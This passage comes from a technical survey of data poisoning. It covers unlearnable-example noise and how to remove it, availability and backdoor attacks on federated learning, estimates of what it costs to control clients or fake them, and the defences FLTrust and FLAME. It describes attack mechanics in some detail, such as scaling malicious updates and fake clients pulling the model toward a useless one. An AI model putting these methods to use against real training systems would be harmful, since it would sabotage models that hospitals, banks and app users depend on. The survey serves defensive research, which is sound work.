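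Data owners can use such changes against unauthorised training. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a company that collected more than three billion face images without consent for commercial face recognition. Nightshade, a tool for artists, has a narrower aim. It alters pictures of a chosen concept, such as dogs, so that an image generator trained on them draws something else when a user asks for a dog.

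### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, started from the fact that training learns little from an example the model already gets right. If the model gives the correct label a probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and the push to raise that label's score is $1-p$. For a model guessing among ten classes, $p$ is 0.1 and the push is 0.9. At $p = 0.99$ the push is 0.01, which is 90 times weaker. So they looked for changes that make the loss small, which they call error-minimising noise:

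$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\lVert \delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, w)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any colour value may change, normally 8/255. The inner minimum finds the change that makes each image easiest to classify, and the outer minimum trains the parameters $w$ on the altered images. The data owner alternates between the two:

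1. Train a network on the altered images for a few steps.
2. Adjust each image in small steps that lower the network's loss, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat until the network gets nearly all the altered images right, then publish the images.

When Huang and colleagues altered the whole CIFAR-10 training set this way, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 94.8% to 19.9%. The noise also worked on networks other than the one used to generate it. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when all images of a class shared one noise pattern. Even random patterns, one per class, stopped the network from learning, but only after about 15 passes through the data, so a trainer could avoid the attack by stopping early.

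### Adversarial examples as training data

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* does the opposite and makes each image as hard as possible for a network with parameters $w^*$ that has already trained on clean data:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, w^*)$$

Huang and colleagues had tried such noise, with a different pattern for each image, but networks still learned from the images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the disagreement to the number of steps used to compute the noise, which works with 250 steps but not with 20.

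With 250 steps, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.6% to 6.3%, which is worse than guessing. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, it fell from 66.6% to 1.5% when the noise pushed every image of a class towards the same wrong class.

The victim's network scored below guessing because the noise taught it to link the features of one class with the label of another. For example, noise that pushes pictures of dogs towards "cat" adds faint features that networks use to recognise cats, but the pictures are still labelled "dog". The network learns these features as signs of a dog, then classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. The researchers observed this pattern of errors. When they relabelled the altered images with the classes that the noise pushed them towards, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%. A trainer could use this relabelling as a defence only with the network that produced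 the noise, which had to be trained on clean data.

### The noise as a shortcut

Error-minimising and adversarial noise are made in opposite ways, yet both work. To find what the patterns have in common, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, giving each pattern its image's label. It fitted error-minimising noise with 100% accuracy and adversarial noise with 91.5% or 100%, depending on the version, but clean images with only 49.9%. The labels are therefore much easier to learn from the noise than from the images.

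The two-class example used for backdoors shows why this matters. Let $z$ again be the evidence from the shape, and let the noise add a feature $v$ that is +1 in every training image of one class and −1 in every image of the other. The score is

$$a\,z + b\,v$$

If training raises $b$ to 6 while $a$ is still about zero, the loss on every image is about 0.0025, and almost nothing pushes $a$ up any more. A real network must also learn to detect shapes before it can compute $z$, and such a small loss barely trains it to do so. A clean test image has $v = 0$, so its score is about zero and the network's answer is a guess. A new network has a high loss on the altered images at first and learns the noise from them, so it is wrong to say that error-minimising noise leaves "nothing to learn".

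A backdoor also teaches a network a false cue, but the network still learns the real task from training images without the cue. The attacker then adds the cue at test time to get a chosen answer. With unlearnable examples, every training image carries a cue, and the network fails because clean test images don't have it. Adversarial noise is a partial exception, since clean images do contain the features it adds, but under a different label.

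Yu and colleagues also tested whether an easy cue is enough by itself. They generated random patterns that cluster by class, without using images or a network, and added them to CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 13.5%. Generating the patterns took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for either of the other kinds of noise.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) instead bases its explanation on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It finds that mutual information falls along with accuracy in every effective method. The two explanations may be compatible, because a network that relies on the noise would also keep less information about the picture.

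### How a trainer can undo the noise

*Adversarial training* was the first effective countermeasure. The trainer computes new worst-case changes to the images throughout training, so the network learns to ignore small changes, including the owner's. This restored accuracy to about 79% for error-minimising noise and 83% for adversarial noise. However, it needs much more computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A ResNet-50 trained this way on clean ImageNet data scores 47.9%, compared with 76.1% under ordinary training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) countered adversarial training with noise that minimises the adversarial training loss itself.

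Methods that need much less computation also worked. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tested simple image compression against 12 kinds of noise and restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.7% on average. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and much of the noise is in that detail.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, used a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in steps. They first add noise to the protected image $\tilde x$:

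$$\bar x = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\tilde x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The diffusion model then removes noise until the result looks like a natural image. Suppose colour values run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.9. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while the owner's change is at most 0.06, so the random noise drowns it. The shapes survive if $\alpha$ is not too small.

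The table shows the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in their tests.

| Noise in the training set | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 92.9% | 85.0% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising | 24.9% | 92.1% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Adversarial | 7.9% | 9.6% | 83.4% | 90.7% |
| Robust error-minimising | 20.5% | 75.8% | 83.7% | 88.5% |
| Random patterns by class | 10.8% | 57.1% | 69.0% | 85.7% |

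Converting the images to greyscale nearly cancels one kind of noise but does nothing against another, so a trainer who doesn't know which noise the owner used would have to try several methods. The diffusion model worked against every kind of noise tested, even when it was trained on a different data set. It worked less well on harder tasks. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the robust noise from 13% to only 40%, compared with 80% for clean data.

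Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that invisible noise cannot protect images, and support this with a theorem that a larger change by the owner takes more random noise to remove. The theorem bounds how far the cleaned image is from the original, and only for their method, so it does not prove the general conclusion. Their stronger argument is that the owner has to choose the noise before publishing and cannot change it afterwards, while the trainer can keep the images and wait for a better way to clean them.

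The trainer may not need to clean the images. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) reports that networks learn both the picture and the noise early on, and that the first layers then come to rely on the noise. A training schedule designed to prevent this defeated all the leading poisoning methods of the time.

### Clean images in the mixture

All the figures so far assume the owner controls the whole training set. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the other 20% clean, accuracy was 86.9%. In the two-class example, clean images have $v = 0$, so the network can classify them correctly only by learning the shapes.

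Training on only the clean 20% of the images gave 84.3% accuracy, so adding the other 40,000 images raised it by less than three points. The protection therefore nearly succeeds if the owner wants the images to be worthless to the trainer, but it fails if the owner wants to damage the model.

An owner who controls every example of a class can do more. When Huang and colleagues altered only the pictures of birds, the network misclassified most clean birds and did about as well as before on everything else. They also altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face-recognition dataset. The network recognised clean photographs of these people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. But a system that only has to decide whether two photographs show the same person still worked well on the 50, because it had learned to compare faces from the other people's photographs. The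 training set also contained no clean photographs of the 50, which would be hard to arrange for anyone whose friends post pictures of them.

*Beyond Full Poisoning* argues that the usual goal contradicts itself when some data are clean. Training lowers the loss on clean images while the owner tries to raise the loss on images of the same kind. Its solution is to pick a bad model and steer training towards it, much as Lu and colleagues did with added examples. The bad model trains on the clean images plus the owner's images with random wrong labels. A second model trains on the clean images plus the altered images with their correct labels. After each training step $t$, the owner adjusts the noise to reduce

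$$\frac{\lVert w^{\text{bad}}_{t+1} - w_{t+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert w^{\text{bad}}_{t+1} - w^{\text{bad}}_{t}\rVert^2}$$

which is the gap between the two models relative to the size of the bad model's last step. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where clean data give 94.2%.

| Share of images altered | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 | Limit 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 72.0% |
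| 60% | 91.3% | 83.9% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 78.0% | 60.2% |

The method does substantial damage only at three times the usual limit and with at least 40% of the images altered. At that strength, the model does worse than it probably would if trained on the clean images alone, so the trainer benefits from finding the altered ones. Training a separate model on each source of data identified the altered source every time. The paper argues that a trainer who discards the owner's images still hasn't used them, which is a fair reply if the owner's aim was to prevent their use.

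### Pretrained networks and newer noise

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to design noise that still works when clean images are mixed into the training data. Their method is to raise the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier would make because the classes overlap. They prove that their noise raises this error, and in their experiments the effect persists after clean images are added.

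In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that the noise lowers accuracy less when training starts from a network already trained on other images, as developers usually do. Most earlier tests started from random parameters. A pretrained network can already detect shapes, so it is less prone to learn the noise first. In their setup, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 84.1% accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 data, and still reached 61.8% after training on data with error-minimising noise. One other method barely lowered accuracy, to 82.7%.

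Their remedy makes a pretrained network rely more on the noise than on the picture. For example, they add the noise for "cat" to a picture of a dog and adjust the noise until the network classifies the picture as a cat. This lowered accuracy to 14.4%. The noise survived JPEG compression except at the lowest quality, where accuracy rose to 68%. The main experiments do not include cleaning the images with a diffusion model. All images in a class share one noise pattern, which Yu and colleagues had warned against because anyone who obtains a single original image can work out the pattern and subtract it from the rest.

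*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) proposes another noise designed to resist defences, and *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) proposes another defence. No published noise has been shown to withstand all known defences, and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that its own noise is less effective against the best ones. But the defences reduce accuracy on clean data somewhat, so the noise may still deter a trainer who has plenty of other images.

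### One client with altered images

Researchers do not seem to have tested the effect of one client in a federation altering all its images this way, so it has to be inferred from results on centralized training.

These results suggest that a single client altering its own data would do little harm. If five hospitals hold equal amounts of similar data and one alters all of its images, 20% of the data contain noise. In Huang and colleagues' central test, that share lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 94.4%. One phone among millions would have no measurable effect. The main exception would be a client that holds nearly all the examples of some class, such as the only hospital that treats a rare disease. The shared model might then fail on that class, though the hospital could cause a similar failure by leaving those records out.

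The inference is uncertain because central training mixes all the images, whereas a client trains alone for a while before the server averages its update with the others. The altered client's model could learn the noise in that time, and some of it could end up in the average.

The nearest experiments have different aims. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), some vehicles in a federation alter benign records to resemble extreme malicious ones and keep the label "benign". The attackers want to preserve clean accuracy, which stays almost constant as more vehicles attack, so the attack is closer to a backdoor. *FedEM* (2025) uses error-minimising noise in federated learning to protect clients' privacy while keeping the shared model useful.

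A dishonest client also has little reason to choose this method, because nobody inspects its images or labels. *Beyond Full Poisoning* uses an elaborate procedure to imitate a model trained on wrong labels, but a client can simply train on wrong labels. Invisible noise would make more sense for an outsider who supplies images to honest clients, for instance through a public collection that several hospitals download.

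## How many clients an attacker can control, from 2021

A client that alters only its own data does little harm in a large federation, so the danger depends on how many clients an attacker controls. In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that earlier work on availability attacks had assumed an attacker who controlled 20% to 50% of clients, which nobody could do with phones. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of them would be 250 million devices.

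The four researchers put the plausible limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which is lower because the attacker has to break into each device. They based these limits on published surveys and a specialists' discussion at a Google workshop, and two of the researchers worked at Google. The limits are informed estimates, not counts of compromised phones.

### What it costs to control a phone

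An attacker who wants to send false updates could buy phones for about $25 each and root them, which removes the operating system's limits on what the owner can change. The attacker could also rent an undetected botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker then has to evade malware scanners and Google's device checks, and needs skilled engineers to keep up with an app whose training code changes often.

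Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker with this much access to other people's phones could make money directly, from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. They also consider an insider at the app's maker, who might control 10% or more of the clients but could probably control the server too, and then wouldn't need the clients.

This is a convincing argument against an attacker controlling 25% of clients, but a billion phones is the wrong total for judging smaller shares. Google trains separate Gboard models for different languages and regions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that these federations range from about 830,000 phones for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil. The table applies the $25 price to a billion phones and to the federation in Portugal.

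| Share of clients | Phones, of one billion | Price | Phones, of 830,000 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion | 207,500 | $5.2 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million | 830 | $21,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 83 | $2,100 |

The prices cover only the phones. Each phone would also have to use the right language, pass Google's checks, and be idle, charging and connected to Wi-Fi. Even so, one determined person could buy 83 phones, so the 0.01% limit looks too low for the smaller languages.

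### Small shares in simulation

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients and designed stronger attacks than earlier ones. In their data poisoning attacks, the dishonest clients pool their examples, make extra copies with random noise and flip all the labels. An honest client has about 20 to 50 images, but a dishonest one trains on as many as 50,000 because more mislabelled data produces a larger and more harmful update.

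In this model poisoning attack, a dishonest client trains the model to increase the loss on its examples, then enlarges the resulting update as far as the aggregation rule allows. Plain averaging sets no limit, so the client multiplies the update by as much as $10^{20}$.

The table shows accuracy with plain averaging. FEMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits, and Purchase of shopping records.

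| Data set | Clients | Picked per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Their data poisoning results support this, but their model poisoning results do not. FEMNIST lost ten points and Purchase nine under model poisoning, and they elsewhere describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service. The FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent, since a later passage gives losses of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning.

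The damage may be greater than the table shows, because Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, not its final accuracy. They report that the shared model stops learning as soon as the server averages in one enlarged update. An operator who tests the model after every round and keeps the best copy would get the accuracy in the table, but one who releases the last version might release a useless model.

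Very few updates did this damage. In the FEMNIST runs, the server collected 25,000 updates over 500 rounds, and 0.01% of that is two or three. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of the 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the figure there can only be the probability of selecting a malicious client.

### Why the size of a round matters

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to random selection, because in most rounds the server picks no dishonest client. If a share $s$ of clients is dishonest and the server picks $n$ from a large federation, it gets at least one dishonest client with probability

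$$1-(1-s)^n$$

Their simulated servers picked 25 or 50 clients per round, whereas Gboard's used 6,500.

| Dishonest share | Rounds with a dishonest client, 50 per round | Rounds with a dishonest client, 6,500 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 5% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | practically all |

If 0.01% of phones were dishonest, about every second round at Gboard's scale would include one, and with plain averaging that one phone could ruin the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues noticed this effect when they enlarged the rounds, which made model poisoning more harmful under plain averaging but not under the other aggregation rules.

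Their case for robustness therefore depends on the server limiting the effect of each update. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when the attacker controlled 1% of clients, which is 100 times the limit they consider plausible for model poisoning. In one 5,000-round test with 0.1% of clients under the attacker's control, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with clipping.

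Clipping is the practical choice for large rounds because the server processes each update only once. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which for 6,500 phones means about 21 million comparisons between updates with millions of parameters. Clipping also limits each update's influence to that of the largest honest one, so one dishonest phone every second round has little effect.

An even simpler defense against data poisoning is to cap the number of examples each client may train on. A data poisoner doesn't alter the training program, so the program can enforce the cap.

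### Lower accuracy or hidden triggers

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied availability attacks because they consider these the greater threat to commercial systems. Such an attack affects every user, and a company could use one to make a competitor's product slightly worse. They also argue that a loss of a few points of accuracy would go unnoticed.

That last reason is weaker for a product already in use. Xu and colleagues report accuracy differences as small as 0.11% from Google's live tests of Gboard models, so an attack that made a new model worse than its predecessor would probably show up, but one that only reduced the improvement would not.

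A backdoor is harder to notice in either case, and it may also need fewer clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that flipped labels can plant a backdoor in a federation with state-of-the-art defences, although they hardly affect overall accuracy even without a defence. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, eight clients, or 0.01% of the federation, were enough to plant a backdoor under plain averaging. That share is exactly the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The small losses in the simulations are therefore not evidence that a small share of clients can't plant a backdoor.

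### Backdoors under stricter conditions

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues compared fourteen federated learning platforms and tested backdoors under conditions they consider realistic. Eleven of the platforms list no safeguard against poisoning. The other three, IBM's, Alibaba's and one called Flower, offer Krum or similar rules.

The count somewhat overstates the problem. Six of the fourteen platforms only simulate federations, and nine of the eleven offer differential privacy, which Chen and colleagues list under privacy rather than security but which normally involves clipping.

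Chen and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were dishonest. In each round the server picked ten clients at random and combined their updates by plain averaging. The clients had uneven data, some trained for less time than others, and some lost their connection before sending an update. Most earlier studies reported a backdoor's success in the last round, but Chen and colleagues averaged it over the last tenth of the rounds and measured how much it varied.

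Under the usual idealised conditions, several backdoors came close to full success on many data sets. Under stricter conditions, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, Wang and colleagues' attack with rare inputs kept working, while the split trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse at every share of dishonest clients. On shopping records, the split trigger had a high success rate at one share of dishonest clients, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that same share. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles.

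Chen and colleagues did not let attackers enlarge their updates, arguing that this visibly damages ordinary accuracy. But model replacement depends on enlarging the update, so its poor results here provide little evidence about the original attack, which did not noticeably lower accuracy in a single round. The study tested only plain averaging, so it cannot show how much protection clipping would have added.

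The study concludes that existing evaluations substantially overestimate poisoning risk in general, but its evidence covers only backdoors because this version omits its incomplete results for availability attacks. The shares of attacker-controlled clients it tests are also 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. Researchers have not agreed on a realistic figure. Mouri and colleagues, also in 2026, tested shares from 1% to 30%, including in a simulated federation of 10,000 devices.

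### Chances of being picked in successive rounds

Chen and colleagues also argue that attackers can rarely act in consecutive rounds. They calculate that if the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, an attack lasting five rounds has a probability of $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible.

That is the chance that the server picks one particular client in five given rounds. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them in each round. If 10 of the 100 clients are dishonest, the largest share in the study, the server picks at least one of them in

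$$1-\binom{90}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} \approx 67\%$$

of rounds. The chance of this happening in five given rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. On average, the attacker would complete a streak of five after about 20 rounds. With a single dishonest client, the 0.001% is correct, and the average wait is about 111,000 rounds.

The argument works better against attacks that need several dishonest clients in the same round. If 10 of 100 clients were dishonest, fewer than 1% of rounds would include four or more of them.

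Gboard's older system had a timer that kept a phone from taking part again for one to six days. This prevented a single phone from joining five rounds in a row, but several phones could still take turns.

### Clients that do not exist

The cost argument assumes that the attacker has to control real phones. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, had the attacker invent clients instead, using free software that imitates many Android phones on one computer. A fake client has no real data and knows only the shared model $w$ that the server sends it. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

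$$u = \lambda\,(w' - w)$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number. All the fake clients pull towards the same bad model in every round, so their shifts add up. Cao and Gong also tried random noise and updates that reverse the model's latest change. On shopping records, with the trimmed mean, these lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, while the steady pull lowered it by 32.

That test had 1,000 genuine clients and 100 fake ones. With plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model to guessing. Clipping helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, combining it with the trimmed mean gave at best 68% accuracy under attack, whatever the clipping limit, compared with 85% without an attack. A tighter limit narrowed the gap, but it also restricted the honest clients' updates.

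Cao and Gong present this as a rebuttal of Shejwalkar and colleagues. They add that plain averaging isn't robust even if the attacker controls only a few real phones, because the server might pick one near the end of training, and a security claim has to cover the worst case. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed there would be no fake clients, because they think an operator who can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether operators can keep fake clients out.

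In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) think the number of clients an attacker can control depends on the operator. Gboard and Siri have protections against fake clients, they write, but apps that rely on third-party federated learning software may not. They also tested an attack that combines real and fake clients. The attacker hijacks a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data and uses the generated images to compute convincing updates for many fake clients.

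Their cost estimate assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 has the app, so a client with real data costs $100. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 20% dishonest clients and the median as the aggregation rule. In a similar test without an attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues had reached 84% accuracy.

| Dishonest clients | Cost | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
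| 1 real, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 real, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 real | $20,000 | 10.6% |

One hijacked client made the fake clients almost as harmful as 200 hijacked ones, at about an eightieth of the cost. Clipping did not prevent this kind of attack either. When 10% of clients were dishonest, one hijacked client and 110 fake ones reduced accuracy to 49.5%, compared with 41.7% for 100 hijacked clients.

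These prices are for a federation of about 1,000 clients. An attacker would need 2.5 million fake clients to control 20% of a federation with 10 million genuine phones, and each fake client would have to get past the operator's checks. The attack is a realistic threat to a small app with open enrolment and a much smaller threat to Gboard.

### Hospitals and banks

Random selection cannot protect institutions that all take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions whose customers or patients supplied poisoned data. Some runs spread the dishonest contributors evenly across the institutions, and others concentrated them in a few. The attacks had almost no effect on accuracy, even with plain averaging.

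This test covers only dishonest customers. Shejwalkar and colleagues left out model poisoning by a member bank as impractical, partly because an intruder would have to stay in the bank's systems for a long time. Attacks that gradually reduce accuracy do require this, but model replacement needs only one round.

If a member of a small federation turns dishonest, the shares of attacker-controlled clients assumed in older research are realistic. Intel's OpenFL software, which has been used in medical research, addresses this risk with protected hardware at each institution, which lets the server check which program produced an update before accepting it. An institution could still feed false records to the approved program.

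### How deployed systems train

Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, describe production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. By then Google had trained more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy. They also note that the work done on clients' devices can be difficult to verify.

In the method that Xu and colleagues describe, each phone clips its own update before sending it, and the server adds noise to the total. Clipping on the phone is enough against data poisoning, because the phone still runs the genuine program, but an attacker who replaces the program could skip the clipping. For two of the models, Google also used secure aggregation, so the server could not check the length of any single update. Protection of those models against model poisoning depended largely on Google's device checks.

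The 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues describes Google's newer system, which removes this weakness because the phones only upload examples. Random selection no longer limits the attacker, though. The Japanese keyboard model used every upload about once, so an attacker who supplied 0.1% of the uploads would supply about 0.1% of the training data. But the uploads arrive before training starts, so the attacker can't study the shared model or time an attack for the last rounds.

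Other operators may still be exposed to model poisoning. In the system Meta described in 2022, phones compute the updates, and protected hardware on the server only combines them. Hospitals have trained models together on medical records, and banks have done so on payment data to detect fraud.

Arguments for and against a serious threat rely on simulations, cost estimates and companies' accounts of their own systems, not on recorded attacks against federated learning systems in use. The three real cases in the NIST taxonomy (Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal) involved services that gathered their data centrally. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because an operator may not notice a backdoor or a small loss of accuracy.

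The Gmail case shows that people will poison a model that costs them money. A fraud-detection model shared by several banks would give criminals a similar motive, and they could supply false examples by making payments. Shejwalkar and colleagues' test of dishonest customers measured overall accuracy, not whether customers could plant a backdoor that lets one kind of fraudulent payment through.

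## Defences for a server that cannot see the data, from 2021

Banks that train a fraud model together cannot search one another's payment records for false examples. Whoever runs the server has only the updates that the clients send, and can inspect each one in some federations, but under secure aggregation can see only their sum. The operator then cannot compare clients or drop one whose update looks wrong.

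### A small trusted data set

Krum and the median compare the clients' updates with one another, so they fail when too many clients are dishonest or when honest ones disagree. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a reference of its own. The operator collects a small set of clean examples, about 100 in their tests. Google, for instance, asks employees to type on Gboard. In every round the server trains on these examples as if it were a client, which gives it an update $u_0$. It then scores each client's update $u_k$ and averages:

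$$t_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u_k\cdot u_0}{\lVert u_k\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert}\right), \qquad u = \frac{1}{\sum_k t_k}\sum_k t_k\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_k\rVert}\,u_k$$

The fraction in the first formula is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The second formula rescales every update to the length of the server's update, then averages them with the scores as weights.

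Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). An honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and scores 0.8. A dishonest client sends (30, −40), which has length 50 and scores 0.6. Plain averaging gives (15.4, −19.7). FLTrust shrinks the second update to (0.6, −0.8), and the average weighted by score is (0.71, 0). The dishonest client has cancelled the honest client's change to the second parameter, but can do little more. If it sends (−30, 40) instead, its update scores 0 and the result is the honest client's update, (0.8, 0.6).

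Cao and colleagues tested this against attacks on overall accuracy and against a backdoor attack in which the attackers enlarge their updates a hundredfold. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them dishonest, and all 100 taking part in every round. The first four numeric columns are error rates.

| Rule | No attack | Attack fitted to Krum | Attack fitted to median and trimmed mean | Attack fitted to FLTrust | Backdoor success |
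|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16% | 24% | 81% | 90% | 100% |
| Krum | 54% | 90% | 51% | 58% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 52% | 72% | 69% | 96% |
| Median | 25% | 64% | 75% | 82% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 18% | 20% | 20% | 2% |

The attacker in the fifth column knows every honest update and the server's own. FLTrust withstood this attack with 40% to 60% of clients dishonest, depending on the data set, though Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack may exist. FLTrust still benefits from the clients' updates: it got 5% of MNIST digits wrong, compared with 21% for a model trained only on the server's 100 examples.

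The trusted examples have to resemble the clients' data. If the operator's 100 patients are all adults, a children's hospital may send an honest update at right angles to the server's. Its score is then 0, so its patients have no influence on the model. Cao and colleagues measured the effect by drawing too many trusted images from one class. On CIFAR-10, the error under the fitted attack was 20% with a balanced set, 27% when 40% of the images came from one class, and 68% when 60% did. At 80%, the model was no better than guessing, even without an attack.

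They also prove that the trained parameters stay within a bounded distance of the best ones however many clients are dishonest. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and trusted examples from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/n_0}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n_0$ the number of trusted examples. For 60,000 parameters and 100 examples that factor is about 24, so the theorem guarantees little for the networks in the tests.

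### Clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, do without trusted data but assume that more than half of the clients in each round are honest. Their defence is mainly for backdoors and has three steps:

1. The server measures the angles between the clients' models and looks for a dense group that contains more than half of them. It discards everything outside the group.
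2. It takes the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and clips the remaining updates to that length.
3. It averages them and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit.

The first step removes updates that point in an unusual direction, and the second shrinks enlarged ones. The noise is meant to counter malicious updates that look ordinary.

Noise alone can remove a backdoor, but it can also make the model much less accurate. In a test on network traffic from smart-home devices, 40 of 100 clients were dishonest. Noise alone needed a standard deviation of 0.10 to bring the backdoor's success rate to zero, and accuracy on ordinary traffic dropped to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

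Like the median, the clustering step can ignore honest clients with unusual data. If four of ten hospitals treat mostly children, the server may drop them in every round even without an attack. An attacker can also exploit the step. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were dishonest and each mixed a different amount of poison into its data, which filled the gap between honest and malicious models. By the reported rates, the filter kept all 80 dishonest clients and removed about 80 of the 120 honest ones. With the filter alone, the backdoor worked every time. All the protection in that test came from clipping and noise, which brought the backdoor's success rate back to zero.

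FLAME's noise level comes from differential privacy, and its argument is that a model which hardly depends on any one participant cannot contain that participant's backdoor. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{S}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $S$ is the clipping limit, and small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a strong guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise in every single parameter would be 4.8 times as large as the longest update the server accepts. No network with half a million parameters would survive that. The noise in the experiments must have been far smaller, which means a very large $\varepsilon$ and almost no formal guarantee. The proof also covers only linear models, as Nguyen and colleagues say. The evidence for FLAME is therefore its test results.

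On CIFAR-10, FLAME cut the success rate of a backdoor designed to evade detection from 82% to 0%, of the split trigger from 94% to 3%, and of the attack with rare inputs from 43% to 4%. It also stopped the only availability attack in the comparison, by Fang and colleagues, raising accuracy from 47% to 91%. Ordinary accuracy sometimes fell by more than the 0.4 points that the paper gives as the maximum, for example from 84.3% to 79.3% in the test with rare inputs.

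### Proving that a hidden update is small

Neither defence works if the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. Researchers have therefore turned to zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove to the server that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses them to enforce a limit on the size of each update.

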